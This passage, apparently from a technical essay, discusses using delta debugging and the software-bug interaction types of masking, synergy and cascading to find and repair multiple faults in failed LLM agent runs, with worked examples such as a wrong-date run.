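In one case, the Mozilla browser crashed when it printed a web page, and the procedure reduced the page's 896 lines of HTML to a single tag in 57 tests. The result isn't always the smallest possible input, because removing two elements at once might leave a shorter input that still fails. Ruling this out could require testing every subset.

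This procedure finds a group of faults in an agent run that is enough to cause failure, but repairing that group may not rescue the run. In the wrong-date run, it would discard the date error because the run fails with the price error alone. A developer who then corrected only the price would still have a failed run, because the date would still be wrong.

If a test records only whether a program fails, delta debugging can shrink an input until it triggers a different bug. *SEDCoT* (2026), a method for translating old COBOL programs with an LLM, therefore attempts repairs with the full input first and shrinks it only in the final round.

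A developer can also apply delta debugging to the repairs, starting with a set of corrections that rescues the run and removing any that aren't needed. For the wrong-date run, the search would keep the corrections to both the price and the date. This approach can find a repair that needs three or more corrections, which GCJR cannot, but it returns only one minimal set. For the skipped-check run, it would keep one of the two corrections and not report the other as an alternative.

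*SkillReducer* (2026) similarly uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions an agent uses to choose its skills. It keeps a minimal set of clauses that still leads to the right choice. The paper assumes that adding clauses to a working set never stops it from working. This may not hold for repairs. For instance, two extra checks might each prevent an error but together use up the agent's step limit.

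### Software bugs that hide each other

Programmers have long had to deal with several bugs in one program. Al-Bataineh, in *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025), distinguishes three ways in which bugs can interact:

- Masking: one bug hides another. For example, a program crashes before it reaches a later calculation that would have given a wrong result.
- Synergy: two bugs together cause a more serious failure than either causes alone.
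- Cascading: one bug changes the program's path so that it reaches a second bug that was previously inactive.

Masking can make an automatic repair tool reject a correct patch. The patch removes a crash, but the program then reaches a second bug and the tests still fail, so a tool that accepts a patch only when every test passes will discard it. A developer would make the same mistake in the wrong-date run by dropping the price correction because the customer still gets the wrong day.

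For masking, Al-Bataineh recommends repairing one bug, searching again and repairing the next. For synergy, a tool should generate a joint patch, and for cascading, it should start with the bug that set off the other. The paper presents a formal model and a plan for future tools, and doesn't measure how well these strategies work.

The evidence on how often bugs interfere with each other is mixed. *An insight of double-faults interactions in program* reports that the probability of interference was below 1% for pairs of bugs injected into the Siemens suite, a standard collection of small test programs. In other experiments with injected bugs, some bugs did hide others, but debugging tools could usually still find at least one. This supports repairing bugs one after another, provided the developer keeps each correct repair while looking for the next.

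These rates may not apply to agents. Two bugs placed at random in a program often affect different calculations, whereas most steps in an agent run contribute to the same final result. A software project also has many tests, some of which will trigger only one of the two bugs, while an agent run usually ends with a single verdict of success or failure.

Developers can recover some of the missing information by checking each requirement separately. In the wrong-date run, a check that the trip costs no more than €600 would pass after the price correction, while a check of the travel date would still fail. The developer would then have a reason to keep the price correction and look for a second one.
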